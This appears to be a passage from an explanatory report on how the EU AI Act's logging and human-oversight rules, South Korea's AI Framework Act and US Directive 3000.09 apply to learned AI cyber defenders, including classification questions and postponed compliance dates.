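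SecODD is a research proposal, and Zeltser's matrix is voluntary guidance. An organisation can make either binding on its staff through internal policy, or on a supplier through a contract, but ignoring them is not in itself unlawful. The European Union's AI Act is binding law. Its rules on logging and human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that covers certain products and uses, including safety components of critical infrastructure.

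The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 12*, these logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deploying organisation monitor the system's operation.

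These purposes do not settle whether a cyber defender's log needs a particular field, such as "order refused". *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation or oversight. Under this interpretation of the law, which is the paper's and not a court's, a cyber defender's log should include what a supervisor asked for as well as what the defender did.

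Article 14 is about people's ability to control the system while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in such a way that its overseers can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its abilities and limits, and detect unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret its output correctly;
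- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and
- interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state.

The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deploying organisation to carry out, or do both. The article sets no deadline like τ_O and doesn't require a person to approve each action. For a cyber defender, "a safe state" would also need a definition. Halting the software may leave a healthy server isolated or an intruder free to continue, so an organisation has to decide in advance what happens to actions already in place.

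### Whether those rules cover a cyber defender

Articles 12 and 14 probably do not apply to most learned cyber defenders. Recital 55, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, states that components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components of critical infrastructure. A recital explains how to read a law but doesn't create duties by itself. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, an article by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald on the Commission's draft guidelines, reports the same exclusion. A defender for an ordinary office network isn't a safety component of critical infrastructure in any case, though a system can be high-risk for other reasons.

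Defenders that can affect physical equipment are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, based on the draft guidelines, places an example cybersecurity monitor for an electricity grid outside the high-risk category. But that monitor only detects threats and alerts staff, and it operates separately from the technology that controls the grid. Le and Stadler's defender can reset the processes that run two water tanks. A similar product at a water company might have a purely cybersecurity purpose and still interrupt the supply by mistake. How to classify such a product is unclear from the example.

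The definition of a safety component allows arguments on both sides. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure endangers them. The provider determines the intended purpose, which favours a vendor that describes its product only as cybersecurity software. A regulator could reply that a wrong reset endangers people whatever the product's purpose. The Commission's draft examples are not fully consistent. They classify one system that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk, but not a similar system whose findings a human operator checks.

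As of December 2026, no provider has to comply with Article 12 or Article 14, even for systems that qualify. The articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to the regulated products covered by Annex I.

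Systems already on the market when the duties begin have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. For a defender that keeps learning, this raises the same difficulty as Zeltser's trigger, because someone has to decide whether retraining is a significant change in design.

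Contracts and the law of negligence and defective products determine who pays for the damage from a wrong response. Neither article settles this, but the logs and oversight records could serve as evidence in a dispute.

South Korea's AI Framework Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Kang and colleagues find that the act and the country's official security guidance give general principles but do not yet specify permitted sets, control states or evidence of due care for cyber defenders. They describe their mapping to Korean practice as operational, not legal.

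### US military policy

Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. It binds the department's own organisations, not private companies. The opening section of the current text, issued in January 2023, excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The exclusion does not distinguish between attack and defence, so a learned defender on a military network is outside the directive, though other rules may apply to it.

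The 2023 exclusion may change. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reports that the memorandum allowed 90 days for the review and update. If that period began on the day of signing, it ended in early September. Anyone who relies on the exclusion should therefore check whether a newer version of the directive keeps it.
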